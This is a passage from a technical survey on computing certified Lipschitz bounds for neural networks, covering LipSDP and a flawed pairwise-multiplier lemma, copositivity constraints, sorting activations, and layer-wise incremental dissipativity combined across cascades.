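That would force $\Delta f = 0$ for every pair of inputs. In the S-procedure, a weight of $1/2$ on this inequality cancels the term $-(\Delta f)^2$ and leaves $\gamma^2(\Delta x)^2 \ge 0$, which holds with $\gamma = 0$, even though the true constant is 1.

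A bound of zero is correct for $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$, where the two neurons do share an operating point. But the calculation ignores biases, so it gives that network and the small network the same bound, and no bound below 1 is correct for both.

Pauli and colleagues found the error in 2020, using a network of the same shape with two tanh neurons. They chose its weights and biases to approximate cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ to within 0.0843. The network's steepest slope is about 0.93, but the LMI was feasible for arbitrarily small gain bounds. They also gave a relu counterexample to the lemma itself. (The printed value of $-2$ should be $-3$, which doesn't affect the argument.) They corrected the error by returning to diagonal multipliers, and *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) also uses diagonal multipliers in its Lipschitz condition.

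Most of the 2019 experiments remain valid. Fazlyab and colleagues had proposed three variants of LipSDP: one with a weight per layer, one with a weight per neuron, and LipSDP-Network, which adds weights for pairs of neurons. Only LipSDP-Network relies on the false lemma, and their comparison with other methods on trained digit classifiers used the other two. They had also reported that LipSDP-Network's bounds nearly matched $\|W_l \cdots W_1\|$, which they used as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. This match does not show that the bounds are accurate, because for the small network $W_2 W_1 = 0$ and LipSDP-Network's bound is also 0, while the true Lipschitz constant is positive.

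### The same problem in feedback loops

Control theorists ran into this problem long ago. The Zames–Falb constraints mentioned earlier relate a component's signal at one moment to its signal at another, much as the coupled multipliers relate one neuron to another. They are valid because the component applies the same function at every moment. Kulkarni and Safonov (2002), in *Incremental positivity nonpreservation by stability multipliers*, showed that the corresponding property for increments can fail. As a result, according to *A rolled-off passivity theorem* (2021), it is difficult to use such multipliers to show that a system's output depends continuously on its input.

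Heath and Carrasco (2024), in *Multiplier analysis of Lurye systems with power signals*, give an example in which a correct bound on the ordinary gain, which compares each input with zero, does not bound sensitivity. Their feedback loop contains a clipping function and a linear part with adjustable amplification $g$. At $g = 0.6$, a constant multiplier proves a finite incremental gain. At $g = 1$, a multiplier that couples different moments proves that the ordinary gain is at most 31.332. They then applied two step inputs of height 2.7, one of them delayed by a single time step. These inputs differ at only one moment, but the outputs keep oscillating out of step, so the ratio of output difference to input difference grows without limit as the time window lengthens.

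### Couplings that are valid for relu

Valid couplings do exist. They belong to the complete set of constraints that Vahedi Noori and colleagues derived from the signs of the pre-activations. Write $D$ for the diagonal matrix of signs of $v$, and $a \ge 0$ for the vector of its absolute values. Then $v = Da$ and $\mathrm{relu}(v) = \tfrac12(I + D)a$. With $D'$ and $a'$ for the other input, the increments are

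$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta v \\ \Delta w \end{pmatrix} = E \begin{pmatrix} a' \\ a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E = \begin{pmatrix} D' & -D \\ \tfrac12(I + D') & -\tfrac12(I + D) \end{pmatrix} .$$

The copositivity tests described earlier check $E^\top M E$ for each choice of $D$ and $D'$. If a test fails, the nonnegative vector on which it fails gives a pair of inputs that violates the constraint.

A single neuron shows why the test requires only copositivity, which is weaker than positive semidefiniteness. Suppose the pre-activation goes from a negative value $-a$ to a positive value $a'$. Then $\Delta v = a' + a$ and $\Delta w = a'$, so the left side of the usual relu constraint, $2\Delta w(\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0$, equals $2a'a$. This form is not positive semidefinite, because it would be negative if $a$ and $a'$ had opposite signs. It is copositive, which is enough here because $a$ and $a'$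 are absolute values and so cannot be negative. For the step from $-1$ to $2$, it equals 4, as before.

While studying this set, Vahedi Noori and colleagues found a new constraint that couples two neurons:

$$(\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2)^2 + 2\,\Delta w_1 \Delta w_2 \ge 0 .$$

If $\Delta v_1$ and $\Delta v_2$ have the same sign, so do the output increments, and both terms are nonnegative. If the signs differ, the slope limits give $\Delta w_1 \Delta w_2 \ge \Delta v_1 \Delta v_2$, so the left-hand side is at least $(\Delta v_1)^2 + (\Delta v_2)^2$. The constraint would still hold with 4 in place of the coefficient 2, because $(a+b)^2 \ge 4ab$. The function $v - \mathrm{relu}(v)$ also has slopes between 0 and 1, so the same argument proves the constraint with $\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i$ in place of $\Delta w_i$.

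A variant of the small network shows what such a coupling can add. Let it have three outputs:

$$f(x) = \big(\mathrm{relu}(x),\ \mathrm{relu}(x-1),\ \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1)\big) .$$

The slopes of the outputs are $(1, 0, 1)$ for $0 < x < 1$ and $(1, 1, 0)$ for $x > 1$, so the Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt2 \approx 1.414$. The product bound is $\sqrt6 \approx 2.449$. With diagonal multipliers the best provable bound is 1.5, reached when both weights are $3/2$. Adding the companion constraint closes the gap. Both neurons receive the increment $\Delta x$, so its squared term vanishes, and

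$$2(\Delta x)^2 - \|\Delta f\|^2 = 2\Delta w_1(\Delta x - \Delta w_1) + 2\Delta w_2(\Delta x - \Delta w_2) + 2(\Delta x - \Delta w_1)(\Delta x - \Delta w_2) .$$

This is an identity, and every term on the right is nonnegative, which proves the bound $\sqrt2$.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested the full set on a network with three inputs, a first hidden layer of two neurons, a second hidden layer of one neuron, and two outputs.

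| Constraints | Gain bound | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal multipliers (LipSDP) | 1.2528 | 0.3 |
| Diagonal, plus the new pairwise constraint | 1.2528 | 0.3 |
| Complete set | 1.1817 | 3.6 |

The largest ratio among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817. The complete set therefore gives the true constant to the digits shown, and LipSDP overestimates it by 6%. The pairwise constraint made no difference here, so the improvement must come from other members of the set.

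The complete set requires too much computation for networks of practical size. For $n = 100$ neurons, there are $4^n \approx 10^{60}$ conditions, each on a matrix with $2n = 200$ rows. Each condition is also hard to check, since no polynomial-time test for copositivity exists unless P = NP. Vahedi Noori and colleagues replaced the test with a sufficient condition that an SDP can handle, which requires the matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and one with no negative entries. The replacement is exact for matrices with up to four rows, or two neurons. They suggest using the complete set to look for families of constraints that require less computation, which seems more realistic than using it directly.

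Even the complete set does not depend on the biases. It cannot improve the bound of 2 for the earlier network $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-1) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$, because the same weights with some other choice of biases produce a slope of 2.

### Activations that sort or reflect

Some activation functions couple neurons by design. GroupSort divides a layer's pre-activations into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is MaxMin, which returns the larger entry and then the smaller. A Householder activation takes a unit vector $r$, leaves $v$ unchanged if $r^\top v > 0$, and otherwise reflects it to $v - 2r(r^\top v)$. Choosing $r = (1, -1)/\sqrt2$ gives MaxMin again. Designers of robust networks like these functions because they preserve the length of gradients during training. The functions only permute or reflect a vector, whereas relu sets some entries to zero.

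None of these activations has separate slope limits for each neuron. If the input to MaxMin changes from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, the first output rises by 1 although the first input stays the same. Yet the Lipschitz constant of MaxMin is exactly 1, because sorting the entries within each of two vectors never increases the distance between them.

One way to apply LipSDP anyway is to write MaxMin with relus:

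$$\max(v_1, v_2) = v_2 + \mathrm{relu}(v_1 - v_2), \qquad \min(v_1, v_2) = v_2 - \mathrm{relu}(v_2 - v_1) .$$

Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, show that this gives a bound of $\sqrt2$ instead of 1. The reason is easy to see from the slopes. If the two relus have chord slopes $s_1$ and $s_2$, the output increments are

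$$\Delta v_2 + s_1(\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta v_2 + s_2(\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2) .$$

The actual function has $s_1 + s_2 = 1$, because the larger and smaller entries always add up to $v_1 + v_2$. But the slope limits also allow $s_1 = s_2 = 1$, which copies $\Delta v_1$ to both outputs and stretches the increment $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, which has length $\sqrt2$.

The repair is to put the missing property into the constraint. Sorting a group never enlarges a difference and always preserves the sum of the entries. With $\mathbf 1$ for the vector of ones, the increments of one group therefore satisfy

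$$\lambda\big(\|\Delta v\|^2 - \|\Delta w\|^2\big) + \mu\big((\mathbf 1^\top \Delta v)^2 - (\mathbf 1^\top \Delta w)^2\big) \ge 0 .$$

The weight $\lambda$ must be nonnegative. The weight $\mu$ can have either sign, since the term it multiplies is always zero. Setting $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0$ recovers MaxMin's constant of 1.

For a Householder activation, the same construction works with the matrix $I - rr^\top$ in place of $\mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top$. The activation changes only the component of $v$ along $r$, replacing $r^\top v$ with its absolute value. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also found the complete set of non-incremental quadratic constraints for a single Householder group. Two semidefinite conditions describe this set, whatever the size of the group, compared with $2^n$ copositivity conditions for relu.

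Pauli and colleagues included two further terms, $\mathbf 1^\top \Delta w\,(\mathbf 1^\top \Delta v - \mathbf 1^\top \Delta w)$ and $\mathbf 1^\top \Delta v\,(\mathbf 1^\top \Delta w - \mathbf 1^\top \Delta v)$, which are zero because the activation preserves sums. In their tests on ordinary feedforward networks, dropping both terms left the bounds unchanged. On residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, they could drop either term, but not both, without changing the bounds. One of the two is always redundant because the first minus the second equals the $\mu$ term.

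For a network with one hidden layer and no extra terms, the condition for a gain bound $\gamma$ splits in two:

$$W_2^\top W_2 \preceq T \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_1^\top T W_1 \preceq \gamma^2 I ,$$

where $A \preceq B$ means that $B - A$ is positive semidefinite, and $T$ has a block $\lambda I + \mu \mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top$ for each group. Choosing $T = \|W_2\|^2 I$ gives the product bound, so any improvement comes from adjusting $T$ to the weights. Take one input, $W_1 = (1, -1)^\top$, a MaxMin layer and $W_2 = (1, 1)$. Without biases the network computes $\max(x, -x) + \min(x, -x) = 0$. Its product bound is 2, and no better bound is possible with $\mu = 0$. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 1$, the matrix $T$ equals $W_2^\top W_2$ and $W_1^\top T W_1 = 0$. This time the certified gain of zero is correct, and it stays correct whatever the biases are.

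Softmax, which turns a vector of scores into probabilities, also acts on a whole vector. Fazlyab and colleagues note that it is the gradient of a convex function and satisfies $\Delta w^\top(\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0$, with a single weight for the entire vector. Their upper slope limit of 1 can be lowered to $1/2$, because for output probabilities $p_i$, the absolute values of the entries in row $i$ of the Jacobian add up to $2p_i(1 - p_i)$, which is at most $1/2$.

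### Measured bounds for MaxMin networks

Pauli and colleagues compared the constraints on MaxMin networks they had trained to recognise handwritten digits, all with more than 96% accuracy. The sampled values below are the largest Jacobian norms at 200,000 random inputs, so they are lower bounds on the true constants.

| Layers, units per layer | Sampled | Group constraints | MaxMin as relus | Product bound |
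|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 16 | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 |
| 2, 64 | 63.35 | 73.77 | 74.31 | 83.98 |
| 5, 32 | 106.35 | 224.53 | 388.0 | 298.41 |
| 8, 32 | 113.34 | 401.03 | 1,078.5 | 780 |
| 18, 32 | 267.32 | 17,432 | – | 73,405 |

The group constraints gave the smallest bound in every row. For the smallest network, an exhaustive search over all reorderings gave an upper bound of 22.02, only 2.5% below the SDP's. In the networks with five and eight layers, rewriting MaxMin with relus gave a larger bound than multiplying spectral norms, so an SDP with badly chosen constraints can give a looser bound than a method that takes much less computation.

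Deep networks remain hard to bound tightly. At 18 layers, the group constraints give a bound that is about a quarter of the product bound but still 65 times the sampled value. Sampling may miss the steepest regions, so part of that gap could come from the sampled value being too low.

The ranking is less clear when the size of the input change is measured by its largest entry. In that case, the relu version gave slightly smaller bounds than the group constraints for two-layer networks with 64 units per layer (870.8 against 885.9) and 128 units per layer (1,033 against 1,059). So neither description of MaxMin is always better, and an SDP could in principle use both at once.

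## Dissipativity of a single layer

A layer multiplies an increment by its weight matrix and then applies the activation functions. The constraints in the last two sections cover only the activation functions. Dissipativity, an idea that control theorists developed for systems such as circuits and machines, extends these constraints to the whole layer. It gives a quadratic inequality between the increments entering and leaving the layer, and a matrix test for whether the inequality holds.

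### Storage and supply

The control theorist Jan Willems introduced dissipativity in 1972 for systems that have memory and exchange something with their surroundings. Let such a system have input $x(t)$, output $y(t)$ and internal state $z(t)$. The supply rate $s(x, y)$ is the rate at which energy, or some other quantity of interest, flows in. The storage $V(z) \ge 0$ is the amount the system holds in state $z$. The system is dissipative if some storage function satisfies

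$$V(z(t_1)) - V(z(t_0)) \;\le\; \int_{t_0}^{t_1} s(x(t), y(t))\, dt$$

for every input, every starting state and all times $t_0 \le t_1$. Storage therefore grows by no more than what the surroundings supply. As van der Schaft (2017), in *Dissipative Systems Theory*, puts it, energy may disappear inside the system, but the system cannot create any.

A capacitor in series with a resistor is a small example. Let the input $x$ be the current, $z$ the voltage across the capacitor and $y = z + rx$ the voltage across the pair, where $r$ is the resistance. A capacitor of capacitance $C$ obeys $C\,dz/dt = x$ and stores the energy $Cz^2/2$, so

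$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{Cz^2}{2} = zx = xy - rx^2 .$$

The surroundings supply power $xy$, and the resistor turns $rx^2$ of it into heat. With $C = r = 1$, a current of 1 flowing for one second into an uncharged capacitor supplies 1.5 units of energy, of which the capacitor stores 0.5 and the resistor turns 1 into heat.

The supply rate can be something other than physical power. Hill and Moylan (1976), in *The stability of nonlinear dissipative systems*, loosely describe a dissipative system as one that absorbs more energy than it gives out, and they point out that different choices of "power input" lead to different kinds of dissipativity. They used the storage function to prove stability. An isolated system receives no supply, so its storage can never increase, and under suitable conditions this keeps the state near its resting point.

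Quadratic supply rates lead to matrix tests. Willems (1972) treated them for linear systems in *Dissipative dynamical systems Part II*. If such a system has a storage function, it has a quadratic one, which can be found by solving a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Willems (2007) recalled in the tutorial *Dissipative Dynamical Systems* that this problem brought LMIs to prominence in control theory.

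### A layer has no memory

The output of a fully connected layer depends only on its current input. There is no state for the storage to depend on, so $V$ is a constant and the left side of the dissipation inequality is zero. What remains is that the supply must have a nonnegative total over every time interval. Holding the input fixed turns this into a condition on each input separately:

$$s(x, y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and its output } y .$$

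Van der Schaft's general criterion gives the same result. A system is dissipative exactly when one can extract only a finite amount of energy from it, starting from any given state. If $s$ were negative at some input, one could hold a memoryless layer at that input and extract energy without limit.

LTH's lecture notes *Nonlinear Control Theory 2017* apply this to a static nonlinearity in a feedback loop, with the storage set to zero. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) treats a fully connected layer as a convolution over a signal with a single position. Because there are no earlier positions, the layer needs no state. A convolution over a longer signal does need one, and the section on convolutional layers covers its storage term.

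### Supply rates on increments

To bound sensitivity, the supply rate has to apply to differences. Write $x$ for whatever enters the layer ($h_{k-1}$ in the full network), $v = Wx + b$ for the pre-activation and $y = \phi(v)$ for the output. The layer is incrementally dissipative with matrices $Q$, $S$ and $R$ if

$$s(\Delta x, \Delta y) = \Delta y^\top Q\,\Delta y + 2\,\Delta y^\top S\,\Delta x + \Delta x^\top R\,\Delta x \;\ge\; 0$$

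for every pair of inputs. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, use this definition. $Q$ and $R$ are symmetric, and $S$ has one row per output and one column per input. Particular choices of the matrices express familiar properties:

| Property | $Q$ | $S$ | $R$ | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain at most $\gamma$ | $-I$ | $0$ | $\gamma^2 I$ | $\lVert\Delta y\rVert^2 \le \gamma^2 \lVert\Delta x\rVert^2$ |
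| Incremental passivity | $0$ | $\tfrac12 I$ | $0$ | $\Delta x^\top \Delta y \ge 0$ |
| Incremental sector $[\alpha, \beta]$ | $-I$ | $\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2} I$ | $-\alpha\beta I$ | $(\Delta y - \alpha\Delta x)^\top(\Delta y - \beta\Delta x) \le 0$ |

Passivity and the sector condition compare input and output increments entry by entry, so they require as many outputs as inputs.

For a scalar function, incremental passivity means that the function never decreases. Passivity and a gain bound are unrelated. For example, $y = -x$ has gain 1 but is not passive, while $y = 100x$ is passive and has gain 100.

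The sector condition has a simple geometric meaning. Completing the square turns it into

$$\Big\|\Delta y - \tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Delta x\Big\| \le \tfrac{\beta-\alpha}{2}\,\|\Delta x\| ,$$

so $\Delta y$ lies in a ball around a multiple of $\Delta x$. A gain bound $\gamma$ is the sector $[-\gamma, \gamma]$, whose ball is centred at zero. Aquino, Rahnama and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks Using Incremental Dissipativity*, prefer sectors for training because the designer can choose the two slopes independently and with either sign. They describe a sector by two numbers called passivity indices, which the section on sector bounds takes up.

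The slope limits of an activation function also fit this form, but the 2022 paper by Pauli and colleagues gives the wrong matrices for them. Its list of examples has $Q = 0$, $S = -\Lambda$ and $R = 2\Lambda$. For a single neuron with $\Lambda = 1$, these give $2\Delta x(\Delta x - \Delta y) \ge 0$, which only keeps slopes from exceeding 1, so $y = -5x$ satisfies it. The correct matrices for slopes between 0 and 1 are $Q = -2\Lambda$, $S = \Lambda$ and $R = 0$. They follow from the activation constraint used in the paper's proofs, so the error does not affect its results.

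### The layer inequality

Suppose that someone proposes matrices $Q$, $S$ and $R$ for a given layer. Checking the inequality for every pair of inputs is impossible, but the activation constraint and the S-procedure together reduce the task to one matrix condition. For slopes between 0 and 1, the activation constraint is

$$2\,\Delta y^\top \Lambda(\Delta v - \Delta y) \ge 0 ,$$

where $\Lambda$ is any diagonal matrix with nonnegative entries. The bias cancels in $\Delta v = W\Delta x$, and substituting this gives an inequality between the layer's own input and output:

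$$2\,\Delta y^\top \Lambda(W\Delta x - \Delta y) \ge 0 .$$

By the S-procedure, the supply rate is nonnegative for the layer if, for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$,

$$s(\Delta x, \Delta y) - 2\,\Delta y^\top \Lambda(W\Delta x - \Delta y) \ge 0 .$$

Collecting the terms gives

$$\Delta x^\top R\,\Delta x + 2\,\Delta y^\top (S - \Lambda W)\Delta x + \Delta y^\top (2\Lambda + Q)\Delta y \ge 0 ,$$

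and this holds for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ exactly when

$$\begin{pmatrix} R & S^\top - W^\top \Lambda \\ S - \Lambda W & 2\Lambda + Q \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

This is the layer LMI of Pauli and colleagues. If some diagonal multiplier $\Lambda \succeq 0$ satisfies it, the layer is incrementally dissipative with the proposed matrices $Q$, $S$ and $R$. For fixed weights $W$, the LMI is linear in $Q$, $S$, $R$ and $\Lambda$, so a solver can search for all four together. During training $W$ is also unknown, and the product $\Lambda W$ makes the condition nonlinear.

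Aquino and colleagues derived the corresponding condition for any slope limits $[\alpha, \beta]$. In the present notation it reads

$$\begin{pmatrix} R + 2\alpha\beta\, W^\top \Lambda W & S^\top - (\alpha+\beta) W^\top \Lambda \\ S - (\alpha+\beta)\Lambda W & 2\Lambda + Q \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

(They write the blocks in the opposite order, and their multiplier is $2\Lambda$.) Setting $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ removes the extra term and gives the previous LMI.

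### One neuron by hand

Take the layer $y = \mathrm{relu}(wx)$ with one input and one neuron, where $w$ is now its single weight. To find its gain, set $Q = -1$ and $S = 0$ and look for the smallest $R$. The layer LMI becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} R & -w\lambda \\ -w\lambda & 2\lambda - 1 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

For nonzero $w$, the bottom-right entry has to be positive, so $\lambda > 1/2$. The Schur complement then gives

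$$R \ge \frac{w^2\lambda^2}{2\lambda - 1} .$$

This is the relu calculation from the first section, except for the factor $w^2$ and a multiplier half as large. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = 1$, where $R = w^2$. This certifies a gain of $|w|$, which is the layer's true Lipschitz constant.

Other multipliers give valid but weaker bounds. For $w = 3$, $\lambda = 2$ gives $R = 12$ and a gain bound of about 3.46, while $\lambda = 0.6$ gives $R = 16.2$ and a gain bound of about 4.02. The best multiplier also depends on the activation function. For leaky ReLU with slopes 0.1 and 1, the best multiplier is $\lambda = 10/9$, and the gain bound is again $|w|$.

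The same layer is incrementally passive when $w$ is positive. With $Q = R = 0$ and $S = 1/2$, the condition is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 - w\lambda \\ \tfrac12 - w\lambda & 2\lambda \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has zeros throughout that row and column, so $\lambda$ must equal $1/(2w)$, which is a valid multiplier only if $w > 0$. The matrix is then diagonal with entries $0$ and $1/w$, so the condition holds. For negative $w$, the layer itself violates passivity. For example, with $w = -1$, moving $x$ from $-1$ to $0$ lowers $y$ from $1$ to $0$, so $\Delta x\,\Delta y = -1$.

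The leftover entry $1/w$ means the layer satisfies a stronger inequality, $\Delta x\,\Delta y \ge (\Delta y)^2/w$, which is the incremental sector condition for $[0, w]$. It implies passivity and the gain bound, and it rules out negative slopes, which the gain bound allows.

Passivity is much harder to obtain with several neurons. The zero block in the top left now forces $W^\top \Lambda = \tfrac12 I$, so the LMI can prove passivity only if $W$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. A symmetric positive definite $W$ would make the linear map $x \mapsto Wx$ passive, but relu can destroy the property. Take

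$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and start from an input at which the pre-activations are 2 and $-1$. They move to 1 and $-6$, so the output changes by $(-1, 0)$ and $\Delta x^\top \Delta y = -1$.

Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, mention a way around this for whole networks. Add a multiple $\mu x$ of the input to a network $f$ whose gain bound $\gamma$ is less than $\mu$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

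$$\Delta x^\top(\mu\Delta x + \Delta f) \ge (\mu - \gamma)\|\Delta x\|^2 \ge 0 ,$$

so the sum is incrementally passive whatever the signs of the weights.

### Directions of amplification

A gain is a single number, so it gives the same bound in every direction. Suppose a relu layer has a diagonal weight matrix with entries 10 and 1. Its gain is 10, so with $Q = -I$ and $R = \gamma^2 I$, the smallest valid $R$ is $100I$. This bound allows an input increment of $(0, 1)$ to produce an output increment of length 10, although the actual length is at most 1.

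Letting $R$ be a general matrix keeps this information. With $Q = -I$ and $S = 0$, the scalar calculation carries over to each neuron separately. The multiplier $\Lambda = I$ is optimal, and the smallest matrix $R$ that satisfies the layer LMI is

$$R = W^\top W .$$

In the example, $R$ has diagonal entries 100 and 1, so it bounds the two directions separately. The important directions need not line up with the coordinates. For the single neuron $y = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2)$, the smallest $R$ has all four entries equal to 1. This gives the bound

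$$|\Delta y|^2 \le (\Delta x_1 + \Delta x_2)^2 ,$$

which is zero for an increment along $(1, -1)$. The gain alone, $\sqrt2$, would allow such an increment to change the output. The largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W$ is $\|W\|^2$, so reducing $R$ to a single gain keeps this eigenvalue and discards the rest of the matrix.

$Q$ does the same for the output. The first layer of the small network $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ sends $x$ to two neurons through the weights $(1, 1)^\top$. Measured by ordinary length ($Q = -I$), its output increment can be $\sqrt2$ times the input increment, and the smallest $R$ is 2. But the network's output depends only on the difference between the two neurons. To measure that difference, choose

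$$Q = -\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{so that} \quad -\Delta y^\top Q\,\Delta y = (\Delta y_1 - \Delta y_2)^2 .$$

With $\Lambda = I$ and $S = 0$, the layer LMI now holds for $R = 1$. The identity behind it is

$$(\Delta x)^2 - (\Delta y_1 - \Delta y_2)^2 = 2\Delta y_1(\Delta x - \Delta y_1) + 2\Delta y_2(\Delta x - \Delta y_2) + (\Delta x - \Delta y_1 - \Delta y_2)^2 .$$

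The layer can stretch an increment by $\sqrt2$, but only along $(1, 1)$, and this $Q$ gives that direction zero weight. A multiple of the identity weights all directions equally, so it cannot give zero weight to $(1, 1)$ alone.

When $S = 0$, it is convenient to write $R = X_{k-1}$ and $Q = -X_k$, where both $X$ matrices are positive semidefinite. Layer $k$ then satisfies

$$\Delta h_k^\top X_k\,\Delta h_k \;\le\; \Delta h_{k-1}^\top X_{k-1}\,\Delta h_{k-1} .$$

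Each $X$ is a layer metric, which measures an increment with a different weight for each direction. Pauli, Wang and colleagues call these matrices directional gains, and Pauli and colleagues point out that they encode a layer's worst-case direction as well as its worst-case gain. The next section joins successive layers by using the output metric of one as the input metric of the next.

A positive definite metric encloses the possible increments in an ellipsoid, while a single gain encloses them in a ball. In *LipKernel*, Pauli and colleagues compare the two on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. An ellipse around the hidden increments gives a Lipschitz bound of 1 for the network, while the best circle gives a bound of almost 2.

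A second example in *LipKernel* shows what functions a network can represent under each description. The task, from the previous section, is to fit a cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$ with two tanh neurons. One network has the weights $(-1, -1)^\top$ and $(-1, 1)$. Its hidden-layer metric can be the same as the small network's, because its weights differ from that network's only in sign and tanh has the same slope limits as relu. It therefore has a certified gain of 1, although each weight matrix has spectral norm $\sqrt2$. Its output falls from about 1.02 at the centre to $-0.03$ at the ends, close to the cosine's fall from 1 to 0. Pauli and colleagues also fitted a network of the same shape in which each weight matrix has spectral norm 1. Its output is much too flat, falling only from about 0.76 to 0.41.

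## How supply rates combine across a cascade of layers

In a feedforward network, the increment that leaves one layer is the increment that enters the next. With $h_l = f(x)$ for the output, the increments form a chain:

$$\Delta x = \Delta h_0 \;\to\; \Delta h_1 \;\to\; \cdots \;\to\; \Delta h_l = \Delta f .$$

Suppose every layer $k$ is incrementally dissipative with its own matrices $Q_k$, $S_k$ and $R_k$. Its supply rate $s_k(\Delta h_{k-1}, \Delta h_k)$ is then nonnegative for every pair of inputs. Each of these $l$ inequalities involves two neighbouring increments, but a gain bound involves only the first and last increments, so the proof has to eliminate the increments in between.

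### The coupling matrix

Control theorists had already worked out how to combine supply rates for interconnected physical systems. The general method in *Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM* (2014) is to add the subsystems' dissipativity inequalities and check that the sum, together with the connections between subsystems, implies the inequality wanted for the whole system. The sum of the subsystems' storage functions is then a storage function for the whole system. *Decentralized Verification for Dissipativity of Cascade Interconnected Systems* (Kanellopoulos, Vamvoudakis and Gupta, 2019) treats linear subsystems connected in a row and splits the check into local ones that need only limited information from immediate neighbours.

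Pauli and colleagues took the cascade condition over for neural networks in 2022. They put all the supply rates and the desired gain bound $\gamma$ into one coupling matrix:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}
\gamma^2 I - R_1 & -S_1^\top & & & \\
-S_1 & -Q_1 - R_2 & -S_2^\top & & \\
 & -S_2 & -Q_2 - R_3 & \ddots & \\
 & & \ddots & \ddots & -S_l^\top \\
 & & & -S_l & -Q_l - I
\end{pmatrix} .$$

The blank blocks are zero. $H$ is block-tridiagonal, meaning that nonzero blocks appear only on the diagonal and directly next to it, because each layer is connected only to its two neighbours. The diagonal block for $h_k$ contains $Q_k$, from the layer that produces $h_k$, and $R_{k+1}$, from the layer that receives it.

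The composition theorem is that if every layer is incrementally dissipative with its $Q_k$, $S_k$ and $R_k$, and if $H \succeq 0$, then $\gamma$ is a gain bound for the network. To prove it, stack the increments $\Delta h_0, \dots, \Delta h_l$ into one long vector $\Delta h$ and multiply $H$ by it on both sides. The diagonal and off-diagonal blocks regroup into the supply rates, which gives

$$\Delta h^\top H\, \Delta h = \gamma^2 \|\Delta x\|^2 - \sum_{k=1}^{l} s_k(\Delta h_{k-1}, \Delta h_k) - \|\Delta f\|^2 \ge 0 .$$

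Hence $\gamma^2\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta f\|^2$ is at least the sum of the supply rates. None of them is negative, so $\|\Delta f\| \le \gamma \|\Delta x\|$.

The proof uses only the inequality that each layer satisfies, so fully connected, convolutional and pooling layers can be mixed freely. This flexibility was the reason for the theorem. Pooling layers do not fit the linear-system description that Pauli and colleagues used for convolutions, so they analysed each layer type separately and then joined the results.

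Two single-neuron layers are enough to see $H$ at work. Let $h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(3x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(2h_1)$, so that the Lipschitz constant of the pair is 6. By the incremental sector condition, $\Delta h_1(3\Delta x - \Delta h_1) \ge 0$ and $\Delta h_2(2\Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2) \ge 0$. If these two expressions serve as the supply rates just as they stand, the bottom-right entry of $H$ is $-Q_2 - 1 = 0$ while the entry beside it is $-1$, and no value of $\gamma$ makes such a matrix positive semidefinite. But a positive multiple of a nonnegative supply rate is also nonnegative. Multiplying the inequalities by 8 and 2 gives

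$$H = \begin{pmatrix} \gamma^2 & -12 & 0 \\ -12 & 8 & -2 \\ 0 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is positive semidefinite exactly when $\gamma^2 \ge 36$. So the theorem recovers the gain of 6, provided the two supply rates are on compatible scales. When a solver searches for $Q_k$, $S_k$ and $R_k$ itself, it finds the scales along the way.

### Layer metrics and the telescoping sum

The simplest way to satisfy $H \succeq 0$ is to make $H$ zero, and this is what Pauli and colleagues do. Going through the blocks one at a time, $H = 0$ requires

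$$S_k = 0, \qquad R_1 = \gamma^2 I, \qquad R_{k+1} = -Q_k, \qquad Q_l = -I .$$

Each layer's input matrix cancels the output matrix of the layer before it. With $X_k = -Q_k$, $X_0 = \gamma^2 I$ and $X_l = I$, the supply rates become differences of the layer metrics from the previous section:

$$s_k = \Delta h_{k-1}^\top X_{k-1}\, \Delta h_{k-1} - \Delta h_k^\top X_k\, \Delta h_k \ge 0 .$$

When these are added up, every term between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes to $\gamma^2\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta f\|^2 \ge 0$. For a network with three weight matrices, the whole proof fits on one line:

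$$\gamma^2 \|\Delta x\|^2 \;\ge\; \Delta h_1^\top X_1\, \Delta h_1 \;\ge\; \Delta h_2^\top X_2\, \Delta h_2 \;\ge\; \|\Delta f\|^2 .$$

The layer LMI establishes the first two inequalities. The last layer has no activation function, so the third inequality reduces to $X_2 \succeq W_3^\top W_3$.

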